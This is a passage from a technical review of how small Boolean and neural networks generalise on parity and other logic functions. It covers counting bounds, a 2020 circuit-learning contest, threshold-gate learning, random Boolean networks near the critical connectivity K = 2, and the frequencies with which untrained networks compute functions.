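At 14 bits, the networks generalised completely once training covered between 0.35% and 0.40% of the table, or about 57 to 66 examples. The predictions for six and eight bits also matched the simulations closely. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of input bits, while the table doubles with each extra bit, so a small training fraction such as 0.33% or 0.3% is less remarkable than it sounds. Gaussian elimination, which assumes that every output is a parity of some inputs, would need only about 16 examples at 14 bits.

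Anshelevich and colleagues then kept the input at eight bits and the training set at 16.4% of the table, which is 42 examples, and added hidden units. The error rose steadily. The formula accounts for the direction of the change:

| Hidden units | Predicted examples m* |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30 |
| 16 | 56 |
| 32 | 105 |
| 64 | 194 |
| 128 | 356 |
| 256 | 648 |

Only the network with eight hidden units needs fewer than 42 examples. The last two predictions exceed the 256 rows in the table, which would be impossible if the formula counted each function only once. For large networks, the formula includes many duplicates.

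With 256 hidden units, the error was close to that of a memoriser, which would get about 42% of all output bits wrong at this training fraction. A network of this size has one hidden unit for every possible eight-bit string, so it can form a complete lookup table. Each hidden unit can check all eight bits and respond only to its own string, and each output can connect to the units for the strings where its answer is 1. In such a table, the answers for the 42 training strings don't constrain the answers for the other 214.

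Anshelevich and colleagues concluded that the smallest network that can perform a task generalises best. They tested only simple tasks but expected the same to hold for complex ones. Their conclusion does not reliably hold for networks trained by gradient descent, since Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996) found in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?* that oversized networks sometimes generalise better.

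### The smallest network for parity

This advice works poorly for full parity if the network consists of ANDs followed by ORs. A hidden unit that ignores one input bit responds to two strings that differ only in that bit, and exactly one of them has an odd number of ones. To avoid mistakes, every hidden unit has to check every bit. The network then needs one unit for each odd string, or 128 units for eight bits, so the smallest sufficient network is a lookup table.

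Making the network smaller than that doesn't help either. A smaller network can still fit part of the table, but only if some units respond to several strings. In parity, a unit that responds to both an odd training string and one of its unseen neighbours must get the neighbour wrong.

Two-input gates that include XOR allow a far smaller solution, the chain of n − 1 gates. The formula of Anshelevich and colleagues can be applied to both designs, counting the gate types as well as the wiring for the chain:

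| Input bits | Rows in the table | m* with n − 1 two-input gates | m* with one AND unit per odd string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 37 | 102 |
| 7 | 128 | 63 | 482 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 104 | 4,758 |

For ANDs and ORs, the estimate is always larger than the table, so counting gives no reason to expect generalisation. For two-input gates, the estimate is slightly above the 32 available rows at five bits, about half of the table at seven bits and a tenth at ten bits. Duplicates inflate the estimate, so a network of five gates or fewer might still generalise at five bits, but its small size is only a weak reason to expect that.

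The minimum size of a parity network therefore depends on which gates are available. The formula also assumes that training finds a network that fits, and does not account for how hard that search is. The search could be hard for a ten-bit chain of XOR gates, because a chain that leaves out even one bit gets only half of the table right.

### Networks of lookup tables

Chatterjee's 2018 networks of randomly wired lookup tables generalised much worse with 16 inputs per table than with 12, because the risk of memorisation lies in the individual tables. A table with more inputs has more entries, so each entry is learned from fewer examples, and in the extreme case from just one.

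This method has trouble with parity at either size. A first-layer table that receives only some of the input bits can store only which output happens to be more common for each pattern of those bits in a partial sample, and this is misleading on the unseen rows. A table that receives all the bits only stores the rows.

*Logic Synthesis Meets Machine Learning* (Rai, Lau Neto and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest on similar problems that Chatterjee helped to organise. Ten teams had to build circuits for 100 Boolean functions, including random logic, image classification and parts of adders and multipliers. For each function they received 6,400 examples for training and 6,400 for validation, and the organisers kept another 6,400 for testing. A circuit could contain at most 5,000 two-input AND gates, with inverters allowed on the connections.

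A team from National Taiwan University compared several methods on all 100 functions:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Average number of gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 90.4% | 80.2% | 304 |
| Decision tree with combined variables | 92.5% | 85.2% | 241 |
| Neural network converted to a circuit | 82.6% | 80.9% | 10,981 |
| Random network of lookup tables | 98.4% | 72.7% | 64,004 |

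The random lookup-table network had the highest training accuracy and the lowest test accuracy, which fits Chatterjee's account of memorisation. The team gave it and the neural network the same number of tables and average number of connections, which makes them useful to compare. They trained the neural network, removed weak connections until no unit had more than 12 inputs, and replaced each unit with a lookup table. They attribute its eight-percentage-point advantage in test accuracy to learned connections. That is plausible, but the two methods also fill in their tables differently.

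The best single method was a decision tree that created new variables. After each round of training, it combined pairs of variables that appeared together near the ends of branches, then trained again with the combinations added. The resulting circuits were smaller and more accurate than those from ordinary trees. The team took the idea partly from Oliveira and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (1993), whose algorithms for building Boolean networks generalised very well on problems with a compact network description.

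Across the teams, however, Rai and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and accuracy. The winning team averaged 88.7% with about 2,500 gates, and the runner-up 87.5% with fewer than half as many. Another team reached 80.3% with only 140 gates. The team that relied entirely on Chatterjee's method came last, averaging 62.4% with 356 gates. That team found that four inputs per table worked best on average, but that adding tables or layers did not reliably help. Extra tables often repeated the same connections and pushed the network towards giving the same answer for every input.

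Circuit size does not measure how many functions a learner could have chosen. When a very flexible search produces a small circuit, a great many other candidates may have fitted the data equally well. Anshelevich and colleagues fixed network size before training, whereas most of the contest teams measured it afterwards.

### Parity in the 2020 contest

Parity on 16 bits was one of the contest's 100 functions. The 6,400 training examples cover just under 10% of its truth table, and the training and validation sets together cover at most 20%.

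Decision trees failed on parity. The winning team, from Tokyo and Berkeley, explains that every split divides the examples between two branches, so the tree runs out of examples to tell apart long before it has checked all 16 bits. A team from Cornell reports that a tree could not learn parity correctly even with 90% of the truth table. Espresso, a standard program that looks for a small circuit of ANDs followed by an OR, could not either. It gives missing rows whichever value makes the circuit smaller, which in parity means extending a row's answer to neighbouring rows whose correct answer is the opposite.

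After the contest, the winning team had more success with binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches can rejoin. A diagram for 24-bit parity needs only 47 decision nodes, one for the first bit and two for each later bit, to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The team started from a diagram of the training examples and merged branches that did not contradict each other, as well as branches that gave opposite answers. The method learned parity on up to 24 bits from 6,400 examples, which cover only 0.04% of the 24-bit table.

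Merging helps because it pools the examples from both branches, while a tree keeps dividing them. The method can detect that the two branches after the first bit have opposite answers only if the training set contains two strings that differ in that bit alone. For any given bit, a random set of 6,400 strings contains about 312 such pairs when the strings are 16 bits long, but about 1.2 when they are 24 bits long. This probably explains the limit, since the team names a lack of contradictory examples as the main reason for wrong merges.

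Two other approaches relied on stronger assumptions about the function. A team from Wisconsin and IBM checked whether the output depended only on the number of ones in the input. Such a function is called symmetric, and for 16 bits it is fully defined by 17 outputs, one for each possible count. The team identified all six symmetric functions in the contest, evidently including parity, with close to 100% accuracy. The Cornell team trained neural networks whose units output the sine of their weighted sum. A sine wave with the right period alternates between −1 and 1 as the number of ones increases, so one unit can represent parity. The team found that these networks did well on parity and symmetric functions generally, but training was less stable than with ordinary units.

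Both successes are real generalisation, since the circuits correctly answered strings that were missing from training. But the researchers supplied much of the rule. A check for symmetry narrows the possible functions from 2^65,536 to 2^17 before the learner has used any examples. The winning team also says its most important method in the contest was recognising standard functions such as adders, a practice the organisers had tried to discourage. High contest scores are therefore weak evidence that general-purpose methods can discover rules on their own.

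### Recovering a circuit from a few hundred examples

*Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (Elser and Lal, 2026) builds the restriction to simple gates into training. Each gate receives m inputs with values −1 or +1 and outputs the sign of their weighted sum. The squares of its weights must add up to m, and the weighted sum must stay at least a set margin, √(m/σ), from zero.

The margin forces each gate to ignore most of its inputs. If a gate relies equally on an odd number k of inputs, each has weight √(m/k), and the smallest sum the gate can produce is also √(m/k). With σ = 3, a gate that relies on five inputs would violate the margin, so a gate can use at most three. It can copy a single input or take the majority of three. Because one input is a constant, the majority gate can also act as a two-input AND or OR. The proof requires every combination of a gate's relevant inputs to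 occur during training, which is much easier with only three.

Elser and Lal train the network by searching for values that satisfy two sets of constraints, rather than by gradient descent. Each training example has its own copy of the network, including the weights. The first set requires every gate in every copy to work correctly. The second requires all copies to have the same weights, and each gate's output to equal the signal that the next gates receive. The algorithm repeatedly finds the nearest values that satisfy each set and uses the difference between them to update the network. It has found a solution when the difference reaches zero.

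The tests used random circuits with 32 input bits, 32 output bits and five layers of gates. One circuit used copy, AND and OR gates, and the other used copy and three-way majority gates, with inverters placed at random. The learner was given the number of layers and their width but not the wiring. With 128 examples, test accuracy stayed well below 100%. With 256 or more, it appeared to be approaching 100%, given enough iterations. 256 examples are about one in every 17 million of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs.

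Elser and Lal estimate the required number with a count similar to the one from 1989. Each of the 160 gates can be set in 43,714 ways, which gives about 2,467 bits for the whole network. Reordering the gates within a hidden layer, or inverting a gate and everything it feeds, leaves the function unchanged. Removing these duplicates reduces the total to 1,868 bits.

Some outputs in these circuits are constant and others duplicate each other, so each example carries less than 32 bits of information about the circuit. Elser and Lal measured 10.6 bits for the AND/OR circuit and 14.2 bits for the majority circuit, and estimated that 176 and 132 examples are needed, respectively. Anshelevich and colleagues assumed that each of the 32 output bits was an independent coin flip, which gives an estimate of 58. In the experiments, 128 examples were too few and 256 seemed to be enough. These results rule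 out 58 but support the corrected estimates only loosely, because the experiments did not try any number between 128 and 256.

For comparison, Elser and Lal trained ordinary fully connected ReLU networks by gradient descent on the same data. After a million steps, test accuracy showed no sign of reaching 100% with any of the training sets, the largest of which had 512 examples. Adding a penalty on large weights, which encourages a network to use few connections, did not help. The restricted gates clearly did better, but the comparison favoured them because the target circuits came from the same family that the method searches.

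The same penalty also affected learning of Rule 30, which updates a ring of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A cell's new value is its left neighbour XOR (the cell OR its right neighbour). On a ring of 16 cells, both methods could learn the rule from 96 examples, about 0.15% of the table. The network trained by gradient descent first fitted every training output without becoming any sparser. The penalty then kept falling while training accuracy stayed at 100%, until test accuracy rose rather abruptly. When the target was two steps of the rule, so that each output depended on five cells, gradient descent had difficulty fitting even the training examples.

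Rule 30 contains an XOR, but each output depends on only three bits, so it is closer to bitwise XOR than to parity. Elser and Lal did not test full parity. With their gates, the XOR of two bits takes three AND and OR gates in total, arranged in two layers. Computing the parity of 32 bits by combining them in pairs would therefore take ten layers, twice the depth of the circuits they recovered.

Their ordinary networks also don't represent gradient training in general very well, because some gradient methods are designed for logic gates. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) describes one that learns which gates to connect and converts the layers into discrete gates one after another during training. On image benchmarks, it produced more accurate networks with up to 37 times fewer Boolean operations. This shows that gradient training can produce compact circuits, though for images rather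 than parity.

### Building a circuit a few bits at a time

Ghoukasian and Kratsios's method, MACCHIATO, builds a circuit from small pieces instead of searching for the whole circuit at once. It ranks the input bits by influence, the probability that flipping a bit changes the answer, and selects the few most influential. It averages over the other bits and uses Espresso to find a small circuit for the selected ones. It then builds another small circuit to correct the training rows that the first gets wrong, and combines the two with XOR. After several rounds, it converts the finished circuit exactly into a ReLU network, so a reader knows which part of the network computes which gate.

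That makes the network's rule readable, but the rule can still be wrong on unseen rows. If the error remaining in every round depends on at most k bits, then for a fixed number of rounds the guaranteed bound on the whole-table error shrinks roughly as √(2^k/T), where T is the number of training examples. The bound is useful when k is small, but for parity on all n bits, k equals n, and the bound is uninformative until T exceeds the table's 2^n rows.

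In principle, the XOR step suits parity very well, since the method could add one bit per round. But as in the search for a chain of XOR gates, no round before the last would show any progress, so nothing would indicate that the method is nearly finished.

Sparse parity should be easier for the ranking step, because each relevant bit has an influence of 1 and every other bit has an influence of 0. But MACCHIATO estimates influence from pairs of training strings that differ in a single bit, and these become scarce as strings get longer. A random set of 6,400 20-bit strings contains about 20 such pairs per bit, while a set of the same size with 30-bit strings would usually contain none for any given bit. Gaussian elimination could identify the parity in the 30-bit case from little more than 30 examples.

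Ghoukasian and Kratsios compared MACCHIATO with networks of the same depth and hidden width trained by Adam, a common form of gradient descent, on random functions that depend on only a few of the input bits. MACCHIATO was more accurate in several settings with little data or where the target suited its small circuits, but less accurate in others. It also finished in cases where Espresso, applied to all the bits at once, ran past a three-hour limit.

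## Boolean networks with different numbers of connections

Each extra connection to a node doubles the length of its lookup table, so the number of connections affects how easily a network can store answers. Most research on this effect uses random Boolean networks, which Stuart Kauffman introduced in 1969 as a simple model of genes that switch each other on and off. Unlike feedforward circuits, these networks can contain loops.

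### How a random Boolean network runs

Researchers randomly choose each of the N nodes' incoming connections and lookup table entries. All nodes then update together at each step. Drossel (2007), in *Random Boolean Networks*, gives a four-node example with one input per node, in which two nodes invert their input and two copy it. The network moves from 1111 to 0011, then to 0100, and back to 1111.

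A network of N nodes has only 2^N possible states, and each state determines the next, so the network eventually enters a repeating sequence called an *attractor*. An attractor can be a cycle, as in Drossel's example, or a single state that never changes.

The original model has no inputs or outputs. In their 2013 study, Goudarzi and colleagues added input nodes, which pass the bits of the test string to randomly chosen nodes, and used an ordinary node as the output. They ran the network for 2N steps so that it could settle, then watched the output node for another N steps. Because an output node can keep switching between 0 and 1, they counted the answer as 1 if the node was 1 for at least half of those N steps.

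Loops can also make a network's answer depend on its starting state, since the same input string may lead to different attractors. In their 2011 study, Goudarzi and colleagues set every node to 0 before each string, which ensures that a network always gives the same answer to the same string. In 2013 they used random starting states. *Guiding the Self-organization of Random Boolean Networks* (Gershenson, 2010) describes very long settling times in densely connected networks, so 2N steps (30 for 15 nodes) may sometimes be too few.

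### Why K = 2 is critical

K is the average number of incoming connections per node, so each node's value is an input to K other nodes on average. If the tables contain zeros and ones at random in equal numbers, flipping one node's value gives each of those nodes an even chance of changing at the next step. One flip therefore causes K/2 changes on average.

At K = 2 this is exactly one change, so a disturbance tends neither to die out nor to grow. Researchers call this value of K critical. Below it the network is in its ordered phase, where most nodes soon stop changing, and above it the network is in its chaotic phase, where small disturbances spread widely. If a share p of the table entries are ones, the critical value is 1/(2p(1 − p)), which is 2 for p = 0.5 and about 3.1 for p = 0.8.

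The same result comes from counting the 16 possible tables for a node with two inputs. The sensitivity of a table is the number of single-bit changes to its input that change its output, averaged over all inputs:

| Two-input table | Number of tables | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 2 | 0 |
| Copy or invert one input | 4 | 1 |
| AND, OR and their variants | 8 | 1 |
| XOR and its inverse | 2 | 2 |

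The average sensitivity of the 16 tables is 1. The two XOR tables, which are the useful ones for parity, are the most sensitive. A network with an XOR table at every node would be chaotic at K = 2, so the critical value of K depends on the tables as well as the wiring.

Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, but in the ordered phase a change at an input is likely to die out before it reaches the output node. This gives some reason to expect networks with low K to have trouble with parity.

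The critical value of 2 holds only for very large networks. *Damage Spreading and Criticality in Finite Random Dynamical Networks* puts the critical value higher than the standard prediction for networks with fewer than 128 nodes. The networks in the 2013 parity experiments had 10 to 50 nodes, so "near-critical" describes a rough range of K there.

### How the genetic algorithm searches

Goudarzi and colleagues trained their networks with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. Each network has a "genome" that lists the two ends of every connection, followed by the lookup table of every node. The 2013 procedure was:

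1. Create a population of random networks.
2. Score each network on a random sample of rows from the truth table. For parity, the score, or fitness, is the share of correct answers.
3. Mutate some genomes at a random place. If that place holds one end of a connection, attach that end to another random node. If it holds a table entry, flip it.
4. Cut pairs of genomes at a random point and swap the parts after the cut.
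5. Pick networks in random pairs and keep the better one of each pair.
6. Repeat until a network has a perfect score or the search reaches its limit.

Mutation moves connections without adding any, so K stays at the value the researchers chose. Individual nodes can still gain inputs that other nodes lose.

An earlier version of the study, by Goudarzi, Teuscher and Gulbahce (2012), in *Learning and Generalization in Random Automata Networks*, gives the input sizes for bitwise AND. The first experiments had these settings, with a population of 50 in each:

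| Network and task | Nodes | Input bits | Generation limit | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, bitwise AND | 50 | 8, 10, 12 | 3,000 | 700 |
| Feedforward, parity | 50 | 3 to 7 | 3,000 | 700 |
| With loops, parity | 20 | 3, 4, 5, 7 | 500 | 400 |
| With loops, mapping | 40 | 3, 4, 5 | 500 | 400 |

### More input bits and smaller training fractions

The first experiments measured the learning probability, the share of perfectly fitting runs that also got every row of the table right. In feedforward networks with K = 2, the fraction of the table needed for a learning probability of 1 fell as the number of input bits rose. This happened for both parity and bitwise AND and confirmed an earlier result by Patarnello and Carnevali.

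A smaller fraction of a larger truth table can contain more examples. Half of a five-bit table is 16 rows, while a quarter of a seven-bit table is 32.

Networks with loops followed the same trend but generalised less well. None reached a learning probability of 1 on parity without training on every row, and results on the mapping task were even worse. Goudarzi and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of network to the larger search space and to outputs that switch between values or take long to settle.

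That explanation is reasonable, but the networks also differed in size and mutation rate. The feedforward networks had 50 nodes and a mutation rate of 0.3, while the networks with loops had 20 nodes on parity and a listed mutation rate of 0.0. The 0.0 may be a misprint, but if it is right, new networks came only from swapping parts of genomes. Goudarzi and colleagues report that the algorithm was very robust to changes in its settings on these tasks, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it. The low scores on mapping are also hard to interpret because many different tables satisfy that task.

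A more basic uncertainty is whether the training rows stayed the same throughout a run. In every generation, the published procedure returns to the scoring step, which uses "a random sample of the input space". If the program drew a new sample each time, s was the fraction of rows used in each generation, and a long run could have used the whole table.

The counting formula of Anshelevich and colleagues gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. If each of 50 feedforward nodes has exactly two inputs, there are about 2^678 ways to set the wiring and tables. A task with one output bit would then need about 680 examples by this formula, but the seven-bit table has only 128 rows. Duplicate settings inflate this estimate, so training on a fixed sample might still have worked, but redrawn samples would explain the success more simply.

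The poor results at small s are inconclusive because the search stops as soon as one network has a perfect score. With three training rows, roughly one random network in eight gets all of them right by luck, so a population of 50 almost certainly contains one at the start. Such a run would end before the program drew many samples.

### Why a higher K makes storage easier

Goudarzi and colleagues then varied K from 1 to about 5 in networks of 15 nodes, using parity on three and five bits. Raising K made runs more likely to fit all their training rows.

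The size of the lookup tables offers a simple explanation. If a 15-node network has 15K connections and their destinations are random, its tables have these expected sizes:

| Average connections K | Table entries in the whole network | Nodes with five or more inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 104 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 274 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 721 | 5.6 |

The number of connections grows fourfold from the first row to the last, while the number of table entries grows 18-fold. A network with many more entries can fit the same training rows in many more ways, most of which do not compute parity.

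A network with low K can still contain either solution to the task. Even at K = 1, a 15-node network has 15 connections, while a chain of XOR nodes for five-bit parity uses eight and a single node that lists every case uses five. K affects how easily the search finds each kind of solution.

At K = 2 and K = 2.5, the share of runs with a perfect fit rose again once training covered more than 40% of the table. Any network that fits a large sample also fits every smaller sample within it, so the rise shows that the search missed some solutions when it had fewer rows. Extra rows may have helped the search avoid dead ends. Goudarzi and colleagues suggest a link between the rise and changes in the network's information capacity near K = 2, and call for tests on other tasks.

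### The average score and the memoriser's baseline

The average whole-table score also rose as K increased. Goudarzi and colleagues concluded that networks with more connections both memorise and generalise better. But memorising more training rows raises the whole-table score even if accuracy on the other rows stays the same.

Suppose a network gets a share a of its training rows right and a share h of the withheld rows. Its whole-table score is

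s × a + (1 − s) × h.

If h stays at one half, the score depends only on how well the network fits the training rows:

| Accuracy on training rows | Whole-table score at s = 0.5 | Whole-table score at s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 66% |
| 85% | 67.5% | 78% |
| 100% | 75% | 90% |

The last row is the memoriser's baseline. The score rises by up to 24 percentage points even though none of the networks in this table generalises at all. A higher K improved the fit to the training rows, so the average score had to rise somewhat.

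On parity, a network whose output ignores even one input bit gets exactly half of the full truth table right, however well it fits the training rows. At low K, some input bits may have no path to the output node. Adding connections can create those paths and raise the score above one half, even if the network only memorises the training rows.

Goudarzi and colleagues also combined the scores for all training fractions into a *cumulative* score, the area under the curve of score against s. A perfect memoriser has a cumulative score of 0.75, because its curve rises in a straight line from 0.5 to 1, so a network can score 0.7 without generalising. The two papers plot the scores as curves, without numerical values or a memoriser's line for comparison. Their finding that the curves rise with K therefore cannot show that accuracy on withheld rows improved.

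The cumulative score was also higher for five-bit parity than for three-bit parity. This difference could come from how the score is calculated. If the area is measured from the smallest possible sample, a single row, a perfect memoriser scores about 0.68 on three bits and 0.73 on five.

Goudarzi and colleagues report no visible effect of network size on any of the cumulative measures or on the training fit. They varied N only from 10 to 20, so larger networks might behave differently.

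### Perfect generalisation at intermediate K

The learning probability does not credit networks for stored rows when much of the table is withheld. On five-bit parity it was highest at K of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and Goudarzi and colleagues describe K from about 1.5 to 3 as the best range for perfect generalisation. When training covered less than half of the table, many runs fitted their training rows but none got the whole table right, as memorisation would produce.

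This is the most interesting result in the study, but the descriptions of it conflict in several places:

- In the text, the networks have 20 nodes and K runs from 1 to 3. In the figure caption, they have 15 nodes and K runs up to 5.
- The text reports no effect of K on the cumulative learning probability, while the caption to the same graph reports an advantage for K between 1.5 and 3.
- The wiring instructions select N × K pairs of nodes and connect each pair with probability 0.5. Read literally, this gives an average of K/2 connections, so the true values of K could be half of those stated.

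The second conflict may come from mixing results from two task sizes. On three-bit parity, K made little difference to the learning probability, which Goudarzi and colleagues attribute to the task's small truth table. They claim an advantage for intermediate K only on larger inputs.

The learning probability can also fall while the number of perfect networks rises, because its denominator, the number of runs that fitted the training rows, grows with K. Suppose that at K = 2, 100 of 400 runs fit and 20 of those are perfect, for a learning probability of 0.20. If 300 runs fit at K = 4 and 30 are perfect, the learning probability falls to 0.10. Goudarzi and colleagues attribute the decline at high K to the smaller share of perfect networks among all possible ones, but an increase in networks that only memorise the training rows would also lower the learning probability.

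A network that has fitted part of the five-bit table seems more likely to have found parity if its K is moderate, provided that the training rows stayed fixed. This would help someone who can see only the training score judge how far to trust it.

### Letting evolution choose K

In the 2011 study, Goudarzi and colleagues let K change during the search. Populations of 30 networks started at K = 1. Each mutation flipped a random table entry and added or deleted a connection, sometimes several times. No node could have more than eight inputs. The researchers repeated the search 30 times for each setting.

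The tasks were three-bit parity, the full adder and a rule that inverts the third bit. In large networks, K settled close to 2 for parity and the full adder when the networks were given at least four truth-table rows at a time. Smaller networks ended with a higher K. In the fits for all eight rows, a tenfold increase in N shrinks the gap between K and its final value about 43-fold for parity and 13-fold for the full adder. For the inversion rule, the gap only halves, and K did not approach 2.

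The one-bit rule is a control. Its networks went through the same kinds of mutation, so mutation alone does not explain the drift towards K = 2 on the other tasks. Selection for a task that combines several bits must have contributed.

These runs did not test generalisation, because each generation used a fresh sample and the search eventually covered every row. Each sample contained four of the eight rows, so the chance that a particular row is missing from 20 consecutive generations is about one in a million, and the search lasted 30,000 generations.

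Sample size mainly controlled how noisy selection was. A network that gets seven of the eight rows right has a 50% chance of a perfect score on four random rows, and one that gets six right has a 21% chance. Selection therefore often failed to distinguish a flawed network from a perfect one. Goudarzi and colleagues note that some populations got stuck when samples were small. They attribute this to limited information, but noisy selection would have the same effect.

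Goudarzi and colleagues also conclude that learning and generalisation work best near K = 2. One piece of evidence is a graph of how often populations had each value of K when their best network had a perfect score, which peaks sharply near 2. But the graph doesn't show the chance of success at each K. If populations spend most of their time near K = 2, most perfect scores will occur there even if K makes no difference. The graph also covers the full adder rather than parity, and only the best 22 of 30 populations.

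### Learning speed at a fixed K

Villegas, Ruiz-Franco and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic noise and deviations from criticality in Boolean gene-regulatory networks*, avoided that problem by holding K fixed and measuring how long the search took. Their networks had 6 to 64 nodes, and K ranged from 0.5 to 3.5. Each mutation moved at least one connection and changed the affected tables. The search kept the new network only if it scored higher.

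The test was stricter than in the earlier studies. The input changed every ten time steps without a reset, so the network had to reach the right answer from whatever state the previous input left it in. Nodes also updated one at a time in random order. A network counted as successful only after it answered 800 randomly chosen inputs in a row correctly.

Three-bit parity took the longest to learn, and networks learned it fastest at one value of K. That value moved towards 2 as the networks grew, and was always slightly below the critical point that the researchers measured in the trained networks. Networks with other values of K also learned parity, but took much longer. Two easier tasks, the XOR of two bits and the inverse of a single bit, took about a hundredth of the time, and K had little effect on how long the inverse took.

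These results suggest that a moderate K helps a search find parity. The networks trained on all eight inputs, so the results don't show whether a moderate K also helps with unseen rows. A quick search may have found the XOR chain, a single node with the right table, or some mixture of the two.

Villegas and colleagues also measured how disturbances spread after training. At K = 2, flipping an input caused more than one further change on average, while flipping an internal node caused less than one. This suits parity, because the answer must depend on every input bit but should not depend on the network's earlier state. Averaging over the whole network would hide the difference between inputs and internal nodes.

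The best K also depends on how reliable the nodes are. When Villegas and colleagues made nodes flip at random with a probability of up to 0.001 per update, the fastest learning moved to lower values of K, well inside the ordered phase, where fewer connections limit the damage from each error. At a probability of 0.01, networks almost never passed the final test.

Another evolutionary experiment suggests that starting near the critical point also helps with tasks other than logic. In *Boolean Networks Design by Genetic Algorithms*, Roli, Arcaroli and colleagues (2011) evolved networks to reach an attractor of a chosen length. Ordered, critical and chaotic starting populations could all succeed, but critical ones performed best overall.

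### Networks with the same number of connections

Two networks with the same K can have very different abilities. To test this, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) trained every possible wiring of three and four neurons on every Boolean function with as many input bits as the network had neurons (*Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*). For four neurons, that meant 4,096 wirings and 65,536 functions, or about 268 million pairs.

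Their neurons hold continuous values and are trained by gradient descent, unlike the nodes of a Boolean network. The input string sets the starting values, the network runs for three steps, and a separate neuron outputs the answer. Each pair was trained ten times from different random weights. Training used the whole truth table because the aim was to find out what each wiring could compute.

Most wirings could compute only a few functions exactly. Those with more connections generally did better, but some sparse wirings outperformed denser ones, and the number of connections alone predicted performance poorly. Predictions were much better when they also used the numbers of two-neuron and three-neuron loops. Together, these three counts had most of the predictive power of the full wiring diagram.

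Without extra neurons, even a fully connected network learned only a small fraction of randomly chosen functions with five input bits, and almost none with six or more. Accuracy improved sharply when Talpir and Schneidman added neurons that received no direct input, even if the connections were sparse. In these larger networks, adding three-neuron loops at the same connection density raised accuracy further, except where such loops were already common.

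This does not conflict with the 2013 finding that feedforward networks did better than networks with loops, because the two studies measured different abilities. Goudarzi and colleagues measured how often a fitted network had the whole table right, while Talpir and Schneidman examined which tables a network could fit. A wiring that can fit almost any table can also fit almost any completion of a partial one, so greater capacity gives no reason to expect that a network will fill in the missing rows according to parity.

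The benefit of loops may also depend on how the networks receive their input. In the 2026 networks, the input appears only at the start, and a neuron with no incoming connections loses its bit after one step. Loops let the network keep that information. Talpir and Schneidman favour this explanation because loop-free networks that spread signals widely still did poorly. In the Boolean networks of Goudarzi and colleagues, the input nodes supply the bits throughout the run, so loops are much less necessary as memory.

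## What untrained networks compute by chance

A network's design makes some functions more likely than others before any training. Researchers can measure this by setting a network's wiring or weights at random many times and recording the truth table it computes each time. In their counting formula, Anshelevich and colleagues treated all functions as equally likely instead of measuring their probabilities.

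### Predicting generalisation from frequencies

The frequencies determine how a very simple learner would generalise. This learner draws random networks until one fits every training row. Its chance of ending with a given completion is that completion's frequency divided by the total frequency of all completions that fit those rows.

Suppose it has seen every row of three-bit parity except 110 and 111. Four completions remain, with these invented frequencies:

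| Answers for 110 and 111 | Networks out of 100,000 | Share of the networks that fit | Held-out accuracy on parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (parity) | 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 0 and 0 (1 only if the input has exactly one 1) | 60 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 and 1 | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 and 0 | 20 | 20% | 0% |

Only 100 of the 100,000 networks fit the six training rows. The learning probability for parity is 10%, and the expected held-out accuracy is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 45%. If the target were the function in the second row of the table, the training rows would be the same, but the learning probability would be 60% and the expected held-out accuracy 75%. The average accuracy over all four possible targets is 50%, consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem.

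Sampling parameter settings evenly rarely samples functions evenly, because many settings can compute the same function. Geneticists have had this problem with canalizing functions, in which one input can fix the output by itself, as a 0 does in AND. *Correcting hidden sampling biases in null models of canalizing Boolean networks* (2026) shows that sampling the parameters of these functions evenly produces too many functions of low sensitivity. Researchers had used this method to create a neutral baseline for real gene networks.

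### Common and rare functions in logic-gate networks

Goudarzi and colleagues trace this way of studying Boolean networks to Van den Broeck and Kawai (1990), who built feedforward networks at random and counted how many computed each function. They found that the frequencies differ enormously and follow Zipf's law. A few functions are very common, and the number of functions with a given frequency falls as a power of that frequency.

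The frequencies changed little once the networks passed a minimum size. This weakens the argument for using the smallest possible network, which assumed that all functions are equally likely. When the frequencies are stable, adding gates barely changes the relative odds of different completions, so a larger network need not generalise worse.

Van den Broeck and Kawai then studied the effect of training, both by calculating it from the sampled frequencies and by annealing real networks. For some functions, the networks switched to generalising once the training fraction was large enough. The switch was sharper and came at a smaller fraction on more complex problems, which they took as a sign of a genuine phase transition. Goudarzi and colleagues later saw the same shift to smaller fractions as they added input bits.

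The functions that made the switch were local maxima, meaning they were more frequent than functions that differ from them in only a few rows. This makes sense, because when only a few rows are missing, those similar functions are the only other possible completions, so a function can be rare overall and still be the most frequent completion.

In a chain of two random gates, the first gate combines bits 1 and 2, and the second combines the result with bit 3. Each gate has one of the 16 two-input truth tables, chosen at random. Of the 256 combinations, 22 always output 0 and only two compute parity. But none computes a function that differs from parity in exactly one row, so parity is a local maximum in probability, and any chain that matches parity on seven rows must also match it on the eighth. A single three-input node with a random table is equally likely to compute any of the 256 functions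 of three bits, so if it matches parity on seven rows, it gets the eighth right half the time.

### Learning curves fixed before training

Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, showed that a full learning curve follows from one property of the untrained networks: how their accuracies on the task are distributed. A network that is right on a share g of all inputs has a probability of g^m of fitting m independent random examples. If ρ(g) is the share of untrained networks with accuracy g, the average accuracy of those that fit is

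G(m) = Σ ρ(g) g^(m+1) / Σ ρ(g) g^m.

For example, suppose that one network in a million is always right, one in a thousand is right on 90% of inputs, and the rest are right on half:

| Training examples m | Perfect networks among those that fit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 61% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 90% |
| 50 | 16% | 92% |
| 100 | 97% | 99.7% |

After 20 examples the average accuracy is 90%, but fewer than one in a hundred of the fitted networks computes the rule. Most of the others get only a few inputs wrong, and it takes many more examples to rule them out. Average accuracy can therefore be high while the learning probability is still low.

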